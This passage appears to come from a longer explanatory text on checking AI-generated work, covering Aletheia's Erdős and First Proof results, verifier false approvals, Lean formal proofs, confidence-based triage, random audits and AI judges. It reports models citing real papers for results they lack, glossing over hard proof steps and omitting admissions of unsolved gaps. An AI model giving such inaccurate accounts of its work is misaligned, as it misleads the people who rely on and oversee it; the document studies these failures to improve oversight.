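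However, repeating the cycle until a proof passes gives flawed proofs more chances to be approved. Suppose the Verifier wrongly approves 5% of flawed proofs. If the Generator submits 20 flawed proofs of the same problem and the Verifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 64%. Revision can correct an error, but it can also remove only the signs of the error that the Verifier had noticed.

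Training with web search can make a model's citation errors harder to notice. Without search, the model often invented papers. After training with search, it did so much less, but it still cited real papers for results they don't contain. In one answer, it attributed a "classical result" on prime factors to a real 1976 paper by Galambos that doesn't contain it. Checking only that the paper exists would miss this error.

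### 700 problems from Paul Erdős

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Between December 2 and 9, 2025, a Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia on the 700 that the site then listed as open. As Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, the team could not have read answers to all of them, so they used the Verifier to filter the responses. It passed 212 as potentially correct.

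Mathematicians then read the 212 responses. Most of these readers were not specialists in the relevant areas. They worked quickly, accepting some mistakes, to cut the list to 27 for specialists to study more closely. The table shows the final count.

| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 200 graded |
|---|---|---|
| No response passed the Verifier | 488 | not graded |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 | not graded |
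| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the gradable responses that passed were fundamentally flawed, and only 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, compared with 82% on PhD-level exercises. Aletheia used a newer model for the exercises, which may explain part of the gap, but a verifier's approval is also less reliable when fewer of the proofs it checks are right. Similarly, a cutoff on AlphaFold 3's confidence can let through more errors for unfamiliar molecules. A team that had tested a verifier only on exercises would trust its verdicts on open problems far too much.

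Nobody graded the other 488 cases, so the study cannot show how many correct proofs Aletheia withheld. In some of them, Aletheia may not have produced a complete proof at all. If 24 of them, about 5%, contained a correct proof that the Verifier rejected, then Aletheia withheld 24 of its 87 correct proofs, or 28%. The published counts are also consistent with Aletheia having withheld none. This is verification bias again, with the grades missing for the failures.

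The same gap makes it hard to say how much the filter helped. If every withheld response was wrong, the filter raised the share of correct answers from 9% across the 688 unambiguous cases to 31.5% among the responses people read. If some were right, the improvement was smaller. Either way, the filter reduced the number of responses people had to read from 700 to 212.

Of the 13 useful answers, five seemed to be new, and three of those solved only part of a problem. The other eight were already in the literature, including five that Aletheia had found there. Earlier in the project, the team had counted nine new solutions. The number fell as they found more of the answers in old papers or realized that the question answered was not the intended one. These investigations took longer than checking the proofs, and the Verifier's approval did little to help determine whether an answer was new or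 addressed the intended question.

Feng and colleagues emphasized their failures as well as their successes, on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They point out that claims about AI speeding up mathematics often leave out the time people spend reading wrong proofs. With a filter like this one, most of the human work is reading wrong proofs.

### Two versions of Aletheia on First Proof

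On February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They kept their answers private until February 13 to see whether AI systems could answer research questions whose solutions were not online.

Google DeepMind ran two versions of Aletheia, A and B, on different Gemini models. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that both versions produced candidate solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four. Nobody intervened while the agents worked.

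Every proof that Aletheia returned also went through a final check, in which Gemini 3 Deep Think acted as a journal referee. It could mark a proof as correct, meaning flawless as written, mark it as fixable and rewrite it, or mark it as wrong. It marked version B's proof for problem 3 as wrong, and the team withheld that proof. The table compares its verdicts on the remaining proofs with those of the experts who read them later.

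| Problem | A: final check | A: experts | B: final check | B: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 5 | fixable, rewritten | correct | correct | misinterpreted the question |
| 7 | fixable, rewritten | critically flawed | correct | correct |
| 8 | correct | inadequate | correct | correct, according to five of seven |
| 9 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
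| 10 | correct | correct | correct | correct |

Nine of the 12 proofs satisfied most of the experts who read them, a much better rate than in the Erdős study. Two of the three failures had passed the final check as correct, and the third had passed after a rewrite. Some of the proofs that experts accepted also didn't deserve the verdict of "flawless". The check was supposed to require precise citations, but many of the solutions lacked them.

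The three failures had different causes. On problem 7, version A relied on the claim that a certain whole number describing a shape must be even whenever the shape has a particular kind of symmetry. This is true under an extra finiteness condition, which the proof never established. On problem 5, version B used an outdated meaning of a technical term, and the experts did not check the rest of its argument. On problem 8, version A's proof was too sketchy in important places.

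Problem 7 also took by far the most computation, partly because it needed more rounds to pass the Verifier. Version B's proof of it was still correct, so long effort may not have been a useful warning here, although it was for the reasoning models that Zellinger and Thomson studied.

Human checkers also made mistakes, and the team later reversed three of the nine human verdicts it had recorded on the 12 proofs before the deadline. Three experts had approved version A's proof of problem 8 after a quick reading. Version B's proof of problem 7 arrived late and few people at hand knew the subject, so the team had guessed that it was wrong. The third reversal, on problem 10, came from a miscommunication. Calculations that assume a perfect human checker are therefore optimistic for research mathematics, at least when the checker is in a hurry.

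None of the seven experts who assessed version B's proof of problem 8 found an error, but two thought it left out too much detail to count as complete. A single probability that a proof like this is right would hide such disagreement about how much detail a proof needs to count as right.

### Choosing the better of two proofs

Google DeepMind's headline result was six problems solved out of ten, with problem 8 disputed. This result uses the better of the two versions' answers to each problem. Individually, version A solved four and version B solved five, counting problem 8.

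Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they used their own expertise to choose the preferred solutions, and that letting people pick the best of several attempts can give a system a very large advantage. Choosing between the two versions at random would have produced 4.5 acceptable solutions on average.

Using the final check to choose between proofs would not have improved on that. Someone who always preferred a proof marked correct to one marked fixable would have chosen the right proof on problem 7 and the wrong one on problem 5. On problem 8 both proofs had the same mark, so they would have had to guess. Their average score would again have been 4.5. Three problems are too few to prove that the verdicts were useless for choosing, but the score of six out of ten depended on the human selectors as well as the agents.

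OpenAI handled the same challenge without a filter, publishing an internal model's attempts at all ten problems. Its staff judged which were likely to be correct. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), they at first believed the proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but withdrew that judgment after reading the official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. They still thought at least five other proofs had a high chance of being correct.

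In this case, it was people who were overconfident. Outsiders could correct them because the proof was public, and could also examine the proofs that OpenAI was less sure about. Two of the five proofs that OpenAI considered likely to be correct were for problems 4 and 6, for which Aletheia had returned nothing. But OpenAI's process involved more human input than Aletheia's. Its staff sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, asked the model to expand steps after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts.

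### Where the errors hide

The first batch of First Proof had no formal grading. For the second, in June 2026, the organizers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 experts as referees, who did not know which system had written which proof. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the verdicts on 39 proofs by four systems, none of which was Aletheia. The referees judged 17 proofs to be essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions, and three to need major revisions. They rejected the other 19.

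The referees noticed a pattern. The proofs often set out routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest ones. Some asserted that a crucial claim followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced several clear examples:

- On problem 8, it spent a long time on easy material and then covered the most important step in one vague paragraph, with citations to well-known works that did not support the claim.
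- On problem 5, it said that a property held everywhere, when the result it cited showed only that the property held almost everywhere. It had itself identified this property as the key point. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.
- On problem 4, it quoted a theorem that was practically the same as the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem.

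This pattern makes spot checks unreliable. If one step in a 40-step proof is wrong, a reader who checks ten steps at random has only a 25% chance of finding it, and the other steps will probably make the proof look correct. Starting with the hardest step and looking up whatever it cites works better. But finding the hardest step takes some knowledge of the subject, so a non-specialist can't easily do this for the expert.

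At least five of the 19 rejected submissions included an admission that the problem was not fully solved. As with the coding agents' reports, admissions of failure were reliable, but most failures came without one. The organizers' summaries mention no admission in any of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's four rejected proofs. OpenAI had instructed the model not to stop until it had a complete proof, which may have made it less likely to admit a gap.

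More computation helped somewhat. ProofCouncil, built by a team mostly from ETH Zurich, used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its main model and added further steps. On the nine problems that ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone both answered, six of ProofCouncil's proofs passed, compared with four of ChatGPT's. ProofCouncil cost about $3,190 to run, compared with $106 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone. Citation errors remained common even in the systems that tried to check citations.

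### A stricter check can reject good proofs

A developer could respond to these errors by making the verifier stricter. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested this on 21 proofs that experts had already judged, most of them from First Proof. A model that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten invalid ones. The two it missed made false claims about unfamiliar mathematics look rigorous.

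Sun then had the model write out every step in more detail and justify each outside result. This version rejected all ten invalid proofs but failed to approve three of the eleven valid ones. One of the three relied on a property that specialists in the area take for granted and rarely state. The model did not account for this convention, so it treated the missing statement as a gap. An agent with this verifier would have withheld three valid proofs without its users knowing.

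Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore set an explicit limit on wrongly rejected proofs. Their aim is to:

maximize P(reject | flawed proof), subject to P(reject | correct proof) ≤ τ

Here τ is the largest share of correct proofs that the user is willing to lose. The system, OSVerify, uses one agent to suggest possible errors and another to decide whether each one is real and serious. It rejects a proof only if the second agent confirms a serious error.

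Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports results for 94 solutions to First Proof problems, 59 of them invalid, with τ set at 5%. The researchers used a weak model to imitate problems at the edge of a system's ability. With a single verdict per proof, staying within the limit required passing every proof. A vote among 16 verdicts caught 36% of the invalid proofs, and OSVerify caught 58%. Additional training raised OSVerify's rate to 62%, so more than a third of the invalid proofs would still have reached a reader.

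Stronger models miss errors too. Liu describes a draft proof in number theory that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra checked over 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify then found one, using an older model. Several models can miss the same error in mathematics, as they do in coding, so their agreement is weak evidence that a proof is correct. Liu helped to develop OSVerify and chose this example, so it doesn't show how often the system finds errors that other checks miss.

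Staying within τ also requires proofs that people have already judged correct. As with any correction fitted on old cases, the limit may not hold on new ones.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean avoids the need to judge a verifier's confidence. Its kernel, a small program that mathematicians have good reason to trust, checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic and earlier steps. The result is the same whether the model that wrote the proof was 99% sure or guessing. Because a computer does the checking, nobody has to choose which proofs to test.

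AI systems used this method for some of the largest results of late 2026. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that a solution can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The Lean version has about 230,000 lines. On November 20, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. Liu puts the Lean version at about 17 million lines. Reading it at one line per second would take more than six months without a break, but nobody has to read it to know that the argument is valid.

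People do have to read the statement at the end of the proof, and the definitions behind it, to check that they mean what mathematicians intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A careless translation of an ordinary statement about subtraction could be provable for that reason alone.

Another difficulty is that an AI system may not translate an existing proof into Lean faithfully. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the formal proof in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that, in general, no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation. A mismatch doesn't invalidate the formal proof, which still establishes the theorem if its final statement is the intended one. But the Lean check then provides no assurance about the written argument,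 which other mathematicians will read and try to reuse.

A team that accepts only proofs formally checked in Lean will also exclude some correct ones, because nobody has translated them or the results they depend on. When the Erdős team considered Lean, only a tiny part of the research literature had been translated into it, so an agent that had to use Lean would have had far fewer known results to build on. Nie and colleagues noted in October 2026 that translating research proofs was still costly.

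The Erdős study gives a rough idea of what formal checking would add. If all 200 gradable responses had been written in Lean, with each problem stated exactly as on the website, Lean would have rejected the 137 flawed proofs and accepted the 63 correct ones. The share of useful answers among those that people had to read would have risen from 6.5% (13 of 200) to 21% (13 of 63). Lean would still have accepted the other 50 because they were valid proofs of the wrong statement.

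Many of those 50 answers were trivial, which would have made a reader suspicious. Others arose because some technical terms have more than one accepted meaning, and the team had not told Aletheia which definitions the website used. The hardest case to spot was problem 75, where Aletheia correctly answered a nontrivial question. The website had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated it there. The team learned this only by consulting outside experts.

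## Auditing confident answers at random

Few research results are in a form Lean can check, so most teams still have to choose which results people read. A fixed confidence threshold can fail because models use the confidence scale very differently. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had five models label about 2,500 messages educators had sent to an AI platform for schools. A message could get any of 72 labels, such as "Grading" or "Unit Planning", and the models stated their confidence in the labels they gave. The researchers then measured how often human coders had given the message the same label.

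GPT-4o never reported a confidence above 0.9. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore have sent all of its labels to people, even though its agreement with the human coders rose from 27% for its least confident labels to 64% for its most confident ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave more than 91% of its labels a confidence of 0.7 or higher, and its agreement with the coders barely changed between confidences of 0.5 and 0.9. Moving a threshold within that range would have changed how many labels people checked but done little to direct them to the wrong labels. Claude Opus 4.8's confidence was the most useful of the five models', with agreement rising steadily from 17% to 83%.

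Liu and colleagues advise testing a model's confidence on the task at hand before using it to sort results. But even when Claude Opus's confidence was 0.9 or above, 17% of its labels differed from those of the human coders. A team that would otherwise accept all such labels needs to keep measuring this rate, which it can do only by checking some of them.

### Sampling from every confidence group

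Choi and colleagues, who sort results into groups by confidence, have people check a random sample from every group, including the most confident one. They then weight each group's accuracy by the group's size:

estimated accuracy = Σ (Nⱼ / N) × (correctⱼ / nⱼ)

Here Nⱼ is the number of results in group j, N is the total number of results, nⱼ is the number people check in group j, and correctⱼ is how many of those checked are right.

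In the 1,000-result case, suppose the team checks 120 of the 150 doubtful results and finds 36 errors, then checks 30 of the 850 trusted results and finds two. The sample error rates are 30% and 6.7%. Weighting them by group size gives an overall error rate of 0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 6.7% = 10.2%, close to the true 11.3%. Pooling all 150 checks without weighting would give 25%, because doubtful results make up 80% of the checks but only 15% of the output.

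The method doesn't need calibrated confidence because this calculation doesn't use the 2% error rate that the system reported for its trusted results. If the system had reported 0.01% for the same 850 results, the estimate would have been the same. Even if the confidence scores were meaningless, the audit would be about as precise as a simple random sample, provided that checks were divided in proportion to group size, because the groups would all have similar accuracy.

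Unless people choose their checks at random, the checks alone establish very little. For example, if they check only the 150 doubtful results, the total number of errors could be anywhere from 45 to 895. A random audit that finds 38 errors and leaves 850 results unchecked allows an equally wide range, from 38 to 888. But a random sample is unlikely to be very unrepresentative, and the team can calculate how unlikely. By Choi and colleagues' formula, 738 checks divided in proportion to group size are enough to estimate accuracy to within five percentage points with 95% probability, whatever the error rates are. Fewer checks are usually enough, because this number covers the worst case.

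### A simulated audit of GPT-5.5

Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, 80.54% of which were right. Using the answer key, they simulated 5,000 audits, each with a different random sample of graded answers, and compared the estimates with the true accuracy. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error with 200 checks. They did not report the error for simple random sampling, but it follows from the standard formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of checks.

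| How the team divides 200 checks | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Equally among confidence groups | 4.56 points |
| At random, ignoring confidence | about 2.8 points |
| In proportion to group size | 2.46 points |
| Best possible division | 2.41 points |

Dividing the checks equally among the groups did badly because most of the answers were in a few large groups. If one of five groups holds 90% of the answers, it gets only 40 of the 200 checks, and the estimate depends almost entirely on those 40. In the simulation, 200 equally divided checks gave an estimate only about as precise as 75 simple random checks would.

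Dividing the checks in proportion to group size helped modestly. A team would need about 250 simple random checks to match 200 proportional ones. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports a gain of similar size. Its method, which comes close to the best possible division, cut the squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling, equivalent to cutting the typical error by up to about 15%. A team that finds the groups inconvenient could check a random sample of all results instead and lose little precision.

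Neyman allocation, the best possible way to divide checks among groups, gives more checks to large groups and to groups whose accuracy is close to 50%. But it depends on accuracies that nobody knows before the audit. Choi and colleagues' practical version starts with ten checks in each group and uses the results to divide the rest. If all ten results in a group were right, a naive calculation would give that group no more checks, and the original circularity would return. To prevent this, the researchers add half a right result and half a wrong one to each group's first ten, so that ten out of ten counts as about 95% accuracy.

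### Why AI judges rarely save human checks

A second AI model could judge every answer cheaply, but its verdicts contain errors too. Suppose the judge accepts a share s of the right answers and a share α of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the model that wrote the answers is then:

accuracy = (share accepted − α) / (s − α)

As a judge on MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If it accepted 65% of some model's answers, that model's accuracy would be (65 − 40) / (84 − 40), or about 57%. People have to check answers to measure the judge's two acceptance rates. Because the formula divides by the difference between these rates, any error in them is greatly magnified when the judge barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

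Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, which makes 56 pairings on each exam. They calculated whether measuring the judge's error rates would take fewer human checks than a simple random audit of the answers. Using the judge would have needed fewer human checks in only 6 of the 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro.

A judge can be right most of the time and still be a poor substitute for an audit. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human checks as auditing GPT-5.5 directly. A judge that accepted every answer would have been right 81% of the time and provided no information. The best pairing was GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, a small, much weaker model, which reduced human checks by about 31%.

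These figures somewhat overstate the judges' value. They leave out the price of the judge's verdicts and the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure α, which is considerable when most answers are right. When the researchers included the price of the verdicts, each of the six pairings saved money only if a human check cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 for the best pairing to $21.55 for the worst. An expert's check of a research result usually costs more than that, so the judge's errors would matter more than its price.

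### Giving every result some chance of a check

Sampling by group is a simple case of a more general method, in which each result has its own chance of being checked and each checked result is weighted by one divided by that chance. In the audit above, doubtful results had an 80% chance of being checked and trusted ones had a 3.5% chance, so each error found stands for 1.25 errors in the doubtful group and about 28 in the trusted group. The team found 36 errors among the doubtful results and two among the trusted ones, which gives an estimated total of 45 + 57 = 102 errors, again 10.2% of the output.

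Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine these weights with a model's own predictions. Applied to error rates, their estimate is:

estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ [ rᵢ + (cᵢ / πᵢ) × (yᵢ − rᵢ) ]

Here rᵢ is the system's reported probability that result i is wrong, πᵢ is the probability that people check it, cᵢ is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, and yᵢ is 1 if the result is wrong and 0 if it is right. The estimate starts from the reported probabilities and uses the checks to correct them. If the system underestimates its errors, the starting point is too low, but on average the correction makes up the difference.

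This works only if every result has some chance of being checked. If a result has no chance, the formula can use only rᵢ, the system's own estimate, so a wrong answer that the system is sure is right won't be counted as an error, however many other results people check.

Giving results a very small chance of being checked also causes problems. Suppose a system reports almost no chance of error for 100 results each week, but eight of them are wrong. If each result has a 0.1% chance of being checked, then in about 99% of weeks the team checks none of the eight, and its estimate of the errors in the group is close to zero. In the remaining weeks, it finds one error, which counts as 1,000 errors in a group of 100. The estimate is right on average over many years but useless in any particular week.

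Zrnic and Candès keep any result's chance of being checked from getting too small by mixing chances based on the model's doubt with equal chances for all. With 150 checks for 1,000 results, the equal chance is 15%, so a half-and-half mixture, one of their default settings, gives every result at least a 7.5% chance. Each error found is weighted by the inverse of its chance of being checked, so none counts as more than about 13 errors.

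Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, applied a version of this method to labels from GPT-4o. The model judged, for example, whether online requests were polite and whether news headlines treated global warming as a serious concern, and it stated its confidence. As human labels came in, a small program learned how GPT-4o's confidence related to its errors and adjusted each text's chance of being labeled by a human accordingly. With GPT-4o's help, the researchers needed at least 25% fewer human labels to get equally precise results.

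Using GPT-4o's labels without any human labels worked badly. For the headlines, the researchers asked whether words such as "expert" and "proven" were more common in articles that shared the concern about global warming. GPT-4o's labels gave the wrong direction for the relationship, and none of the 90% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value. Yet GPT-4o agreed with the human coders better on the headlines than on the other two sets of texts. So a model's errors can distort a conclusion even when the model agrees with people fairly well.

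Stated confidence is much less useful if the team doesn't first learn how it relates to actual errors. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) used GPT-4o labels and confidence scores that Gligorić and colleagues had collected, but set each text's chance of a human label directly from GPT-4o's stated doubt. GPT-4o's stated confidence was often so high that some texts had almost no chance of a human label, and many of the resulting estimates were very imprecise. In another test, on survey data, they set the chances using a model trained on too little data, and the estimates were less precise than with equal chances. They propose estimating how reliable the model's doubt is and moving toward equal chances when it is unreliable. In their experiments, the resulting estimates were essentially never worse than those from equal chances.

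### What it costs to audit trusted results

Every check on a trusted result takes time that the team could have spent on a doubtful one. If the team in the 1,000-result case moves 30 of its 150 checks to trusted results, it misses about nine more errors among the doubtful results and finds two or three among the trusted ones, so it catches about seven fewer errors a week. The table shows the effect of moving more checks.

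| Trusted results checked | Doubtful results checked | Errors found on average | Typical error of the estimated overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 45 | no estimate |
| 30 | 120 | 38 | 4.1 points |
| 60 | 90 | 32 | 2.9 points |
| 115 | 35 | 20 | 2.2 points |

The division in the last row is the best for measuring the overall error rate, but it puts more than three quarters of the checks on results that confidence-based checking would skip, and it finds fewer than half as many errors. A team that wants both to catch errors and to know how many remain needs a division somewhere in between, and the first 30 checks bring most of the benefit.

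Those 30 checks can already reveal a problem. If the true error rate among trusted results is 8%, the chance of finding at least two errors is about 70%. If the rate is 2%, as the system reports, the chance is about 12%. A team that investigated whenever it found at least two errors would notice an 8% rate in most weeks, but would have a false alarm about one week in eight if the rate were 2%. After four weeks, it would have 120 checks and could wait for six errors before investigating. It would then have about a 93% chance of detecting an 8% rate and about a 3% chance of a false alarm.

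At the earlier prices of $1,000 for an undetected error and $50 for a check, the seven additional undetected errors cost about $6,600 a week. Adding 30 checks to the original 150 would be cheaper, if the reviewers have time. The extra checks cost $1,500 a week and prevent about $2,400 in losses if 8% of the trusted results are wrong. If only 2% are wrong, the checks prevent about $600 in losses, so the audit costs a net $900 a week. In return, the team can find out whether it should check all 850 trusted results, which would save a net $25,500 a week at an error rate of 8%.

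### When an audit finds no errors

A clean audit is easy to overrate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, warned surgeons about this when a hospital reports no complications from an operation. If an event doesn't occur in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, provided that n is more than 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows from asking how high the rate p could be if there were still a 5% chance of seeing no events:

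(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Thirty checks without an error are therefore consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%. In the 1,000-result case, where the error rate is 8%, the team would still find no errors in about one week in twelve. To support the system's stated error rate of 2%, the team would need about 150 checks without an error, which would take five weeks at 30 a week. A single error among the 150 would raise the upper limit to about 3.2%.

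A system also has to be well below the error limit to have a good chance of passing the audit. If its true error rate is 2%, 150 checks will find no errors only about 5% of the time. If the rate is 0.5%, they will find none slightly less than half the time. A team that requires an audit with no errors will therefore often reject systems that are good enough, and may do better with a larger audit that allows a few errors.

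The cost rises steeply for very low error rates. Ruling out an error rate above 0.5% takes about 600 checks that find no errors, which cost about $6,000 at the earlier example's price of $10 per check. Ruling out a rate above 0.005% takes about 60,000 such checks, which would cost about $600,000.

Developers of driverless cars have the same problem. American drivers have about one fatal accident for every 100 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimates that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe, which is close to the 300 million that the rule of three gives. A laboratory whose system could make a rare but extremely harmful error also can't check enough random results to rule that error out, so it needs other evidence, such as a formal proof or a deliberate search for failures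 like the one Attenberg and colleagues paid people to conduct.

### What a random audit leaves open

An audit measures how often the system is wrong but doesn't find most of the errors. In the 1,000-result case, 30 random checks of the trusted results find two or three of the 68 errors and leave about 65 in use. Once the team knows the error rate is 8%, it can hire more reviewers or withhold the results, but it still doesn't know which ones are wrong.

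The team may also not know what kind of result is wrong. Suppose again that 50 of the 68 errors are among 100 results from one unfamiliar kind of task. An audit of 30 trusted results will include only three or four of those 100, probably too few for anyone to notice the pattern. If the team makes that kind of task a separate group and draws 15 of the 30 checks from that group, it can expect to find seven or eight errors there, and the cause will be obvious. Choi and colleagues' estimator works with any grouping that people make before they check, so a team can group results by task as well as by confidence.

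An audit also becomes outdated. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that each software update to a driverless car, and each change in its surroundings, may invalidate earlier test results. A model update or a new kind of task may invalidate an audit in the same way. Gligorić and colleagues warn that their method can mislead if the texts change over time. Having to start over limits how low an error rate a team can confirm. If a team audits 30 results a week and replaces its model every four weeks, it never has more than 120 checks of the current model. Even if those checks find no errors, the error rate could still be 2.5%.

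Finally, an audit's accuracy depends on how well reviewers can tell right results from wrong ones. If reviewers notice 70% of the errors they check and never reject a right result, a true error rate of 8% will look like 5.6%. If other reviewers catch every error but also reject 4% of the right results, a true rate of 2% will look like 5.9%. The second system makes errors a quarter as often as the first, but its measured error rate is slightly higher. Checking more results doesn't fix this, because the same reviewers would keep making the same mistakes.

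Reviewers who agree can still be wrong. Liu and colleagues asked an education expert to compare sets of labels for the same message without knowing whether people or models had chosen them. The human coders had agreed on the label "Entire Lesson Planning" about as well as usual. But when only one of the two sets included that label, the expert supported it 56% of the time if it came from a model and 32% if it came from a person. An audit by those coders would have counted some of the models' better labels as errors. This was one expert's judgment, and another might have sided with the coders.

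A team can correct for its reviewers' mistakes as it would for an AI judge's if it knows how often the reviewers miss errors and how often they reject correct results. To measure these rates, it needs a set of results whose correctness it has established more carefully, for example by having several experts check each one and settle their disagreements. Choi and colleagues show that without such information, one verdict per result is generally not enough to determine the true error rate, however many results people check.
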